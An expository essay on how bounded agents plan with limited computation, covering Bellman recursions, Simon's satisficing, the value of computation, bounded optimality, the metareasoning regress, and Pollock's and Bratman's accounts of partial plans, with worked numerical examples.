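# Planning with limited computation, and whether an agent can predict itself

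## What a planning agent has to compute

Planning means choosing what to do now based on what it will lead to. For a chess player, a delivery firm routing its vans, or a person deciding whether to start a degree, the first step matters mostly for what it makes possible later. Economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence share a textbook account of how to plan perfectly: consider every course of action, work out how each would turn out, and take the one with the best expected result. No person or machine can do this for any but small problems, and since the 1950s researchers have asked what a sensible planner should do instead. One difficulty is that there are too many courses of action to check. A less obvious one is that the value of a first step depends on the later steps, which the planner itself will take, so it needs some forecast of its own behaviour.

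### Policies and values

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a system can learn to act from rewards. An agent acts, its surroundings respond with an observation and a number called the reward, and the agent acts again. The *history* is everything that has happened so far. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does, or with what probability, after each possible history. The policy doesn't have to be good, and the agent doesn't have to know it. For example, a person who goes back to sleep after the alarm on four mornings out of five is following a policy.

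The *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a situation, given the policy that the agent will follow from there on. Most authors discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, which keeps the sum finite even if the rewards never end. Value then obeys a recursion that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, a situation is worth the reward expected from the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads. For a fixed policy π in an environment μ:

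$$V^{\pi}(h)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{o,r}\mu(o,r\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma V^{\pi}(haor)\,\bigr]$$

Here $h$ is the history, $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after $h$, and $\mu(o,r\mid h,a)$ is the probability that the environment then returns observation $o$ and reward $r$. The string $haor$ is the history with this round added. The outer sum averages over the agent's actions, and the inner sum averages over the observations and rewards that may follow.

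The *optimal value* is the value a situation would have if every later choice were the best one. Its recursion looks almost the same:

$$V^{*}(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{o,r}\mu(o,r\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma V^{*}(haor)\,\bigr]$$

The optimal value uses a maximum over the agent's actions instead of an average, so it does not depend on the policy π. It therefore contains no information about what the agent will actually do.

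A toy problem in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates the difference. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent moves one square at a time on a five-by-five grid and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from one special square earns 10 and puts the agent on the bottom row. Any move from another earns 5 and puts it near the middle. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves at random can expect a return of 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, from the first special square. This is less than the immediate reward because the agent lands by the edge and will probably bump into it. If the agent plays perfectly, the landing square has a value of 16.0, so the first special square has a value of 10 + 0.9 × 16.0, or 24.4.

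Even the ranking of squares depends on how the agent moves. The square that gives a reward of 5 is worth more than the plain square between the two special ones if the agent moves at random (5.3 against 4.4), but less if it plays well (19.4 against 22.0). To choose between these squares, an agent would have to know how it will move afterwards.

### The growth of search

The optimal value is well defined but hard to compute. An agent with 3 actions at every step has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of actions over 10 steps, which a laptop can check in a fraction of a second. Over 44 steps, it has about 10²¹. Checking these at a billion sequences per second would take about 31,000 years, and adding one more step would triple that time.

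These are only fixed sequences, which the agent follows whatever happens. If the environment can respond to each action in two ways, a ten-step plan that reacts to the responses has to specify an action for 1,023 situations, and there are about 10⁴⁸⁸ such plans. The Bellman recursion avoids evaluating each plan separately. It works backwards from the last step, finds the best action at each history once, and reuses the result, so the work grows with the number of histories, which is about 60 million for ten steps. This is far smaller than the number of plans, but it still grows sixfold with every further step.

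The recursion takes less computation when many histories lead to the same position, as in board games, because each position has to be evaluated only once. That saving is still not enough for backgammon or chess. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) counts about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move and a reply, and 10¹²⁰ for a game of forty moves a side. Shannon concluded that a machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶. He also noted that two players with no computational limits would resign or agree to a draw before making a move.

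Machines still play both games superbly. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, was an early example. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that it may have chosen badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, with little harm to its results, because those positions never came up against expert opponents. To play well, a program needs a good policy only for the situations that arise, which is far less to compute than the full optimal value function.

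### Attention, horizon and computation

A *bounded agent* has too little time, memory, attention or computing power to find the best plan by full search. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) formally define such an agent as having a finite number of internal states, a rule that updates the state after each action and observation, and a policy that depends only on the state. The agent cannot store arbitrarily long histories, so it must treat some different histories alike. This definition covers the AI agents that people have built, but it limits only memory and not the time each update takes, which is often the tighter constraint in planning.

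Three limits matter most for what follows. Attention restricts what the agent takes into account. For example, someone comparing flats may look closely at the rent and floor space but never think to check the night bus. The *horizon* is the number of future steps a plan takes into account. A household that budgets only to the end of each month has a short horizon, and may not set money aside for a yearly insurance bill. Computation restricts what the agent can work out from the things it does consider. *Computational Limits*, a section of an AI textbook, makes the general point that there is not much use in taking ten minutes to work out what was the best thing to do ten minutes ago. A driver, for instance, may still be calculating the fastest route when the car passes the motorway exit.

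More information does not make up for a lack of computation. In a 1967 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so standard decision theory requires the person to compute it, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would end in paradox.

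An agent can also trade the number of actions it considers at each step against how far ahead it looks. With a budget of 60,000 sequences, it can look ten steps ahead if it considers three actions at each step, or fifteen if it considers only two. It may miss the best plan either by not looking far enough ahead or by ignoring an action that the plan requires.

### Simon and the ideal chooser

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon did the most to make these limits a subject of study. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the problem to fieldwork in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together, and they kept quarrelling over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, the managers should have shifted money from one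 to the other until the last dollar did as much good in both. They could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar of either produced. The two officials also had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a patch of green in a grey city, and the other as a place where children could play with adult guidance.

The chooser in those books knew every option and knew, or could compute, what each would lead to. It was certain how it valued the outcomes now and would value them later, and it could compare them all on one scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He set out to replace this ideal with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. The term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957.

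One of Simon's examples was chess. From a middle-game position, there are about 10²⁴ possible lines of play over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. Simon reduced this to fewer than 100 by looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions and stopping at a good one without checking whether it was the best (he later called this satisficing). This was a rough trial on two positions, but the reduction was about twenty-two orders of magnitude, so the roughness hardly matters.

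Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. Simon replied that the assumptions can be tested directly by watching people make decisions. Friedman's defence doesn't help an agent that has to make a choice, because a theory can forecast prices well and still be impossible for the agent to follow.

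Simon also observed in the 1955 paper that part of what we call an agent's environment may lie inside its own skin. The agent has to plan around how fast it can run and how much it can calculate, much as it plans around the weather.

### Why planning needs a self-model

An agent's later behaviour can be a fact of this kind too. Take two options. Option A pays 4 for certain. Option B pays 10 if the agent later chooses well and 0 otherwise. The optimal value of B is 10, so an agent that plans by optimal values takes B. But suppose that this agent will choose well only 30% of the time. The recursion for its actual policy then gives

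$$0.3\times 10+0.7\times 0=3,$$

and it should take A. B is the better option only if the chance of choosing well is above 40%. B might be a cheap flight at six in the morning and A a dearer one at noon, in which case the worth of the cheap ticket depends on whether the traveller will get up.

The 30% has to come from a *self-model*, which is whatever an agent uses to represent its own behaviour, abilities or reasoning. A *self-prediction* is an agent's forecast of its own actions, or of how well it will do. An agent that plans by optimal values also has an implicit self-model, because it assumes it will never choose wrongly. This assumption does no harm if the agent can find the best action every time, but a bounded agent cannot count on doing so.

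Simon's paper includes an example with the same structure. A person selling a house receives offers each day and sets the lowest price to accept that day. Simon showed that the right price for today equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and waiting, assuming the seller also sets the right price on every later day. If there is a last day on which the house is sure to sell, the seller can work backwards from that day. But the result depends on the assumption about later days. A seller who tends to panic in the final week and take a poor offer can expect less from waiting, and so should accept a lower price today.

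### Three things to predict about oneself

An agent may try to predict the choice it is now making, which is odd because the same deliberation produces both the prediction and the choice. For example, a diner who is already sure of ordering the fish seems to have finished deciding.

Predicting one's later choices is more familiar, and it is all that the example of A and B requires. People only partly succeed at it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) says in a passage on human planning that we may plan our future actions, but we do not know which strategy we will end up following.

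Success at a task is different again, because it depends on ability and luck as well as choice. A student can be certain of taking an exam but have no idea whether they will pass. The 30% in the example could represent weak resolve or weak skill. The arithmetic would be the same, but practice might improve the student's skill without strengthening their resolve.

Evidence about how well someone makes one of these forecasts does not show how well they make the others. Someone who predicts exam marks very accurately may predict gym visits very badly. A proof that no agent can predict its present choice, if one existed, would not rule out predicting either exam marks or gym visits.

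### Four views

There are four competing views of how a bounded agent should reason. On the first, the agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply this idea to human cognition in *Resource-rational analysis*, where they try to understand it as the optimal use of limited computational resources. On the second view, the agent should settle on a partial plan and fill in the details when it needs them. The philosopher John Pollock's "locally global" planning is an example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists it beside Simon's satisficing among proposals to change the standard of rationality.

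The third view replaces most of planning with self-prediction. The agent learns how it tends to act, estimates how much each action would be worth if it then continued to act that way, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) designed a theoretical agent that works this way, Self-AIXI, and offered a proof that it eventually performs as well as AIXI, an idealised agent that plans by exhaustive search. The proof is in some doubt. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repeats Wyeth's objection that it rests on unjustified assumptions, and proposes to repair the result by having the agent occasionally explore at random.

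The fourth view holds that an agent cannot predict a choice while deliberating about it, because treating the choice as something to forecast means no longer treating it as something to decide. Someone who accepts this view can still hold that an agent can forecast what it will do next week, and so can still value option B at 3.

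## The view that an agent should weigh the cost of thinking

The first of the four views holds that an agent should weigh the benefit of further thinking against the time and computation it uses. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) gives the example of a chess player in a tournament, who can spend another minute on the current move or save it for the endgame. If the player keeps thinking, they must also choose whether to recheck the move that looks best, study the next best, or look for a new one. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop and act.

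### From Good to resource-rational analysis

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality. An agent with type I rationality maximises expected utility as though thinking took no time or resources. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) quotes Good's 1971 definition of type II rationality: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Good had already suggested controlling a chess program's search in this way in 1968. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson independently published the same idea that year. Matheson started from the theory of information value, which measures how much it is worth to find something out before making a decision, for example by drilling a test well before buying an oil field. The result of a computation can be valued in this way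 too, although the agent learns nothing new from outside.

Eric Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applies the idea to medicine, where delay can harm the patient. He splits the value of a computation into the benefit of knowing more about the diseases and treatments and the disadvantages of computing, mainly the delay. Under enough time pressure, a rule of thumb can have a higher expected value than a full probabilistic analysis, even if the doctor knows that the full analysis would eventually give a better answer. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe MYCIN, an early system for diagnosing infections that could not take time into account. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to confirm an infection, MYCIN could not produce a diagnosis before then, whereas a doctor often has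 to treat the patient based on the early signs.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general procedure between 1988 and 1991. At every moment, their agent either acts or does one more computation, whichever it expects to be more valuable. They tried it on the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

Lieder and Griffiths brought the idea into psychology. In resource-rational analysis, a researcher describes a problem the mind must solve, lists the available mental operations and the time and effort each takes, and works out which strategy makes the best use of them. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ. An apparent error may turn out to be a sensible way to save time or effort. But the method risks explaining too much, because for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy maximises, as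 Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. A resource-rational explanation is therefore only informative if the researcher has independent evidence about how much time and effort the operations take, or if the same assumptions about time and effort also predict behaviour in new tasks.

People seem to be very selective about what they compute. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, including Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) gives the example of the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and the computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second and Kasparov about three, but Deep Blue won by only 3.5 to 2.5.

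### The value of a computation

The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more computation, minus its cost. If the agent will act straight after the computation $c$, this is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i \mu_i'\bigr]-\max_i \mu_i-\mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the agent's present estimate of what action $i$ is worth, and $\mu_i'$ is its estimate after the computation.

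Suppose a player estimates one move at 10 and another at 9. A computation that costs 0.2 will revise the second estimate to 12 with probability 0.25, or to 8 with probability 0.75. In the first case the player switches moves and gains 2. In the second case the player keeps to the first move and gains nothing. The value of the computation is

$$0.25\times 2-0.2=0.3,$$

so the player should think.

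The two possible revisions must average 9, the present estimate, because a player who expected the estimate to rise on average should already have raised it. The computation has value only because it may change the player's choice. If the first move were worth 12 or more, the same computation would have no value, however much the player learned from it.

The best option to investigate can therefore depend on an option that is not being investigated. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal odds. Finding out the exact worth of either reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent should investigate option 1, because it would prefer option 2 to an uninvestigated option 1 even if option 2 were worth only 0.25. If there is also a third option that is certainly worth 1, investigating option 2 becomes the better choice,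 because the agent can take the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The formula above treats each computation as the last, which can make an agent stop too early. Take the moves worth 10 and 9 again, but suppose that each computation subtracts 0.1 from the agent's result and shifts the second estimate up or down by 1 with equal probability. After one computation, the second move's estimate is 10 or 8. Neither is higher than the first move's 10, so the computation has a value of −0.1, and an agent that judges computations one at a time will not start.

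It should start, though. If the estimate rises to 10, a second computation has an even chance of raising it to 11, and is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4. The agent gets this far half the time, so the plan as a whole is worth

$$-0.1+0.5\times 0.4=0.1.$$

Callaway and colleagues give the example of an official who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may be too unreliable to show that a city is safe, but several together might. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-at-a-time rule calls for more thinking, an ideal thinker would think more too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. The rule is exact if each further computation brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

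The repair is to plan the thinking as one would plan a series of moves. Hay and colleagues treat deliberation as a sequential decision problem in which the situation is what the agent currently believes and the available actions are computations, plus the option to stop. Each computation costs something, and stopping pays the estimated worth of the best action. The Bellman recursion then applies to thinking as well:

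$$V(b)=\max\Bigl\{\max_i\mu_i(b),\ \max_c\bigl[-\mathrm{cost}(c)+\mathbb{E}\,V(b')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief state, and $b'$ is its belief state after computation $c$. In the example, if the agent can do at most two computations, the starting point is worth 10.1 instead of 10.

The average number of computations performed by an agent that follows this recursion is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In a particular case, however, there is no limit. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, each equally likely. If the cost of a simulation is low enough, the agent should keep simulating the uncertain option until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. When the numbers are equal, the next two simulations leave them equal with probability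 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3). The agent then knows as much about the options as it did at the start and has the same reason to continue. The total cost of its computations may therefore exceed what the decision was worth, even though it made no mistake.

The recursion assumes that the agent will make the best use of its later thinking, just as the optimal value function assumes that it will make the best later moves. If the agent might not, deciding whether to think can require predicting its own later thinking. Suppose that the player in the example often gets distracted, and follows up a promising first computation only with probability $p$. The plan is then worth −0.1 + 0.2$p$, so the player should begin only if $p$ is above one half. Sezener describes a similar case, in which a player short of time avoids a complicated move because there may be no time later to think through the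 complications.

### Bounded optimality

Type II rationality asks for the best possible series of computations for each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that finding this series may take more work than the decision itself, and that the standard leaves this work out. They propose to judge programs instead. *Bounded optimality* is the property of running the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment:

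$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

$M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each. $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs program $l$, including any losses from being slow.

Their example is a computer with eight megabytes of memory playing chess under tournament rules. A program that searched every line to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would run out of time and lose. Only finitely many programs fit in the memory (the number has about twenty million digits), so at least one of them must have the best expected results. A standard of this kind can therefore always be met, although nobody may know which program meets it.

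Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose the sorter has three reading procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the most accurate procedure alone scores 0.21 on average, because it often doesn't finish in time. Running the fastest procedure and then the middle one scores 0.25, the best possible. The sorter can do this without calculating whether more thinking would be worthwhile, so an agent can be bounded-optimal without any metareasoning.

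Rationality is now a property of the program, and a rational program can still produce a wrong act. The sorter will sometimes send a letter to the wrong bin when a slower procedure would have read the address correctly. Russell and Subramanian compare this change to the move in moral philosophy from judging individual acts by their consequences to judging general rules by theirs. The standard also depends on the hardware, since the best program for a slow machine may be a poor one for a fast machine. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it.

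The strict definition is fragile, because a small change in the machine's speed can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore add an asymptotic version, modelled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every level of complexity $n>n_0$,

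$$V_{\min}(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ \ge\ V_{\min}(l',M,n,\mathbf{E}).$$

$V_{\min}$ is the program's worst result in environments of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$ (or with $k$ times the memory). So the program would match any other program in complex environments if its machine were faster by some fixed factor.

A program can meet this looser standard without knowing the deadline. One construction runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, and so on, and returns its best answer when time runs out. In the mail-sorting example, this construction, run on a machine four times as fast, outperforms the best program designed for the actual distribution of deadlines. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on $k$. A factor of four may be acceptable, but the definition also allows a factor of a billion.

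### The regress

Calculating whether to think also takes thought. In the first chess example, examining the second move was worth 0.3. If working out that figure took effort worth 0.4, the player would have done better to play the first move at once. Estimating that effort in advance would take thought too.

Ortega and colleagues object that metareasoning leads to a regress. A perfectly rational agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises its utility $U(\pi)$. If that search takes too much computation, an agent using metareasoning maximises $U(\pi)-C(\pi)$ instead, where $C(\pi)$ is the cost of evaluating the policy. But the agent is then trying to maximise another function perfectly, $U'(\pi)=U(\pi)-C(\pi)$. This new search has its own cost $C'$, which the agent has left out, and including it creates yet another problem with its own cost. They conclude that an agent cannot fully account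 for its own resources for deliberation. It may still use metareasoning, but metareasoning cannot be the formal definition of rationality under limited resources.

Economists ran into the same problem when they began explaining imperfect choices as the result of optimal decision procedures. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) notes that if an agent settles for imperfect actions because better ones take more effort to find, it should settle for imperfect procedures too. In one of Lipman's examples, an agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent could try to test the number on a calculator, but may not know whether the calculator can do it. It could buy a book of algorithms first, but would then have to judge whether the book is worth buying.

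An infinite regress can be harmless. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, distinguishes regresses that settle on an answer from those that do not. If every level above the third yields the same answer as the third, an agent can stop there and lose nothing. Mongin also describes a firm for which the answer never settles. The firm's best output depends on the wage rate, and it pays programmers, at the same wage, to compute a schedule showing the best output for every wage. Once the firm counts their pay, computing the best output for today's wage alone is cheaper than computing the whole schedule. But to know which figure to ask for at each wage, the firm needs another schedule, which also costs money to compute, so each level of calculation overturns the one below it.

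This result depends on Mongin's assumptions that a rule always costs more if it prescribes more distinct decisions, and that the wage affects the costs at every level. With other costs, the regress could be harmless. Mongin therefore presents the result as an argument that optimising is sometimes irrational, not as a general impossibility theorem.

### How hard metareasoning is

A practical version of the objection, which doesn't depend on an infinite series, is that even the first level of metareasoning may be too hard. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this for three kinds of problem in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003).

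One problem is how to divide computing time between several tasks. Suppose a newspaper has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much any amount of computation would save in each city. In those five hours it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. A sixth hour would change the whole allocation, because the newspaper could then save 4 units by spending all six hours on the third city. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which none is known. The problem is easy if each additional hour on a task brings less improvement than the hour before. Real algorithms often don't meet this condition, because many have a set-up phase that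 brings no improvement.

Choosing which option to evaluate first is also hard. Conitzer and Sandholm proved it NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if the agent can evaluate each option only once and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

The hardest of the three problems is choosing tests to identify one's situation. A robot at the edge of a floor sees a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and a wrong guess would destroy it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, since a yes would leave only the staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something and listening for it to land, even though that test alone could never identify the gap. This problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited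 time.

All three are worst-case results, so many particular cases may be easy. Conitzer and Sandholm say that they do not mean the results as an argument against metareasoning. They rule out a general method that always finds the optimal allocation quickly, assuming that NP-complete problems cannot be solved quickly. Sezener reports that Lin and colleagues also proved that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning for a general class of problems. An agent that already reasons well may therefore do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer.

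A moderate amount of thinking can still be better than either extreme. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, which involves adjusting a large number of weights. Random changes take almost no computation but achieve little. Newton's method finds an excellent step but needs a lot of computation to do so. Stochastic gradient descent finds rough steps quickly, and often does best because it can take so many of them.

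### Stopping by rule

People do stop deciding how to decide, usually very soon. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), sees the problem as explaining why it is rational to stop. The simplest answer is a fixed rule. A diner who allows five minutes for the menu does not have to work out whether a sixth would be worthwhile. Mongin agrees that such rules end the regress, but points out that an agent who follows one is no longer optimising and that the rule may be grossly inefficient. For example, five minutes may be far too long for a menu with three dishes.

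A program can learn a better rule from experience. Callaway and colleagues trained one to estimate the value of a computation from three quantities that are easier to calculate: the benefit if this computation were the last, the benefit of perfect information, and the cost. In one test, the program could buy up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. It scored 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The problem was small enough for Callaway and colleagues to compute the optimum, and the trained rule scored at most 5.19% below it. The trained rule beat the one-at-a-time rule by 20.3% on average.

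This shows that an agent can weigh the cost of thinking nearly perfectly without solving the full problem each time. But training took 500 rounds of adjustment with 2,500 practice decisions each, or 1.25 million decisions in all. If training uses resources worth 100 units of reward and the learned rule gains 0.3 units per decision, it takes 334 decisions to make up for the training. A learned rule is therefore more useful for decisions that recur often, such as choosing chess moves or sorting letters, than for rare ones, such as whether to emigrate.

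Software that chooses machine-learning methods automatically already works this way. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, describe auto-sklearn, which begins with methods that did well on earlier data sets. Another tool, ML-Plan, decides when to stop looking for new methods and start comparing the best ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that any of these tools manages its computation in a provably optimal way.

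### Leaving the optimisation to someone else

Bounded optimality does not require the agent to find its own program. An engineer can spend a month designing a rule that a sorting machine then applies to every letter for ten years, so the design time per letter is tiny. But the engineer's time is limited too, and the engineer has to decide how long to spend on the design, so the regress continues with the engineer instead of the agent. Misjudging how long to spend may matter little, however, when the design time is spread over so many letters.

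Evolution avoids even this, since natural selection does not deliberate. Animals with wasteful ways of deciding leave fewer descendants. But selection can only favour variants that have arisen, and it favours those that reproduced well in past environments. There is therefore some reason to expect animals to have evolved a decent stopping rule, but not the best one. Lipman adds that evolutionary models in economics also have to start from assumptions about behaviour.

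Another reply leaves the optimisation to a theorist who describes the agent from outside. Lipman starts with the actions open to an agent, adds every way of investigating them, then every way of investigating those investigations, and so on. An ordinary infinite series may not include everything, but Lipman proves that a longer, transfinite one always reaches a point where nothing new appears. The theorist can then say that the agent chooses whatever it perceives as best among all its options, including all its ways of thinking further. Only the theorist goes through the series, to show that a consistent description exists.

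The solution of Ortega and colleagues also describes the agent from outside. Their agent tries to maximise $U$ and never calculates $C$, the cost of its own thinking. When it unexpectedly runs out of time or computing power, it has to act on the best policy it has found. To an observer, it looks as if the agent had deliberately maximised $U-C$. Similarly, an exam candidate who works until the invigilator calls time may seem to have made a sensible decision to leave the last answer unfinished, though the candidate never chose to. Ortega and colleagues measure the cost by how much deliberation changes the agent's initial tendencies to choose.

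### Whether an outside optimum can guide the agent

A designer can use bounded optimality as a goal and as a standard for comparing programs, but it doesn't help an agent in the middle of a decision choose whether to think for another minute. The agent would first have to find the best program for its machine, which is much harder than making the decision. An agent that can rewrite its own program has the same problem, because it is its own designer and has to do the search itself.

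The theorist's description helps the agent even less. Lipman's proof shows that a suitable description exists but does not construct it, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. Telling an agent to choose what seems best to it gives it nothing it could act on. Mongin doubts that adopting the theorist's point of view works even as theory. If the theorist defines costs only up to some level, the agent may fail to optimise beyond it, but defining them at every level brings back the regress, now as a problem for the theorist.

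An optimum calculated from outside can still become useful advice if someone turns it into a rule that the agent can follow with little computation. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats policies, meaning rules for choosing computations, as mathematical descriptions of strategies that a person could use. The person does not have to repeat the calculation, but does need some reason to trust the rule, such as a record of good results in similar decisions. Without such a rule, an agent can still roughly estimate the value of computation, though it cannot also prove that it spent the right amount of time on the estimate. It can think longer when the stakes are high, the leading options are close and further thought might realistically reverse the choice.

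## The view that an agent should settle on partial plans

The second of the four views is that a bounded agent should settle on a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. It should leave most of the details open and from then on think mainly about how to carry the plan out.

### Satisficing

Simon's *satisficing* is a rule for when to stop searching. The agent sets an aspiration level, the lowest result it will accept, and looks at options one at a time until one reaches that level. It takes that option without checking whether a later one would have been better.

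Suppose that someone looking for a flat rates each one from 0 to 100, that all ratings are equally likely, and that each viewing takes effort equal to 2 points. If they accept the first flat rated above 80, they will view five on average and end up with one rated about 90, which leaves 80 points after subtracting the effort. No other aspiration level gives a better result, but levels of 60 and 90 both leave 75, so a rough guess at the level loses little. Aiming much too high is a more serious mistake. At a level of 98, the search takes 50 viewings on average, and the 100 points of effort exceed the flat's likely rating of about 99.

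Anyone who could calculate the level of 80 would be optimising again, with the cost of the search included, like Simon's house seller who works out the right price for each day. A satisficer doesn't need to know how good the available flats are likely to be. In Simon's 1955 paper, the level rises if acceptable options turn up easily and falls if they don't, so a person who began at 98 would lower it after a few weeks. Like the diner's five-minute limit, this rule ends the regress of deciding how to decide, though the level may be poor at any given moment.

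### Improving one overall plan

Unlike flats, which a buyer can judge separately, plans overlap and interfere with each other. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock still has an agent compare rival plans by expected value before it adopts one. He later argued that choosing the highest-ranked plan cannot be the general rule.

One reason to settle on partial plans is that plans differ in scope. A plan to buy groceries might be worth 10, and a plan to buy groceries and then phone a friend might be worth 13. The longer plan ranks higher, but the shopper doesn't have to choose between them, since she can buy the groceries now and think about the phone call later. An agent can raise the value of almost any plan by adding something unrelated to it. A plan that couldn't be extended would have to cover everything the agent will ever do, and no bounded agent can construct one.

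The value of a plan depends on what else the agent intends to do, so comparing only plans that conflict doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a person's plans for the next few days are worth 50 in total, including 5 for collecting a parcel in town on Saturday. A day at the coast would add 8 and a visit to the museum in town would add 6, so the coast ranks higher when only those two are compared. But going to the coast would mean giving up the parcel, for a total of 50 − 5 + 8 = 53. Going to the museum would still allow the person to collect it, for a total of 50 + 6 = 56.

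Pollock's alternative, *locally global planning*, works like this second calculation. The agent keeps one overall plan, considers small changes to it, and makes those that raise the expected value of the whole plan. It never has to finish planning, because it can improve the plan as time allows and act on the current version.

An agent that works this way can get stuck. Collecting the parcel on Monday and spending Saturday at the coast would bring the total to 58. But to get there from the museum plan, the agent would have to make both changes at once, because moving the parcel alone gains nothing and switching to the coast alone makes the total worse. The agent could also consider pairs of changes, but there are many more pairs than single changes.

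Pollock also argues that plans should stay schematic until the agent has to act. Someone who walks to the kitchen to make an espresso doesn't plan where each foot will land, and may decide only on arrival whether to grind the beans or fill the boiler first. A traveller can decide to fly to Los Angeles before knowing the flight times. The agent will usually know more later, and a schematic plan is less likely to conflict with new goals.

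### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known theory of why agents settle on plans in advance. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) gives two reasons why people don't just wait and decide when it's time to act. The first is that deliberation takes time, and they may have too little of it by then. The second is that plans help people coordinate. Bratman's wife can arrange to meet his flight on Sunday only if he has already settled on taking it.

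Once Bratman intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening, he has a specific problem to solve, which is how to get from the hotel to the airport. The solution has to fit with his other plans, so he rules out an afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. That leaves a taxi and a bus, and he can weigh speed and convenience against cost. He has to consider only these two options instead of everything a person might do on a Sunday.

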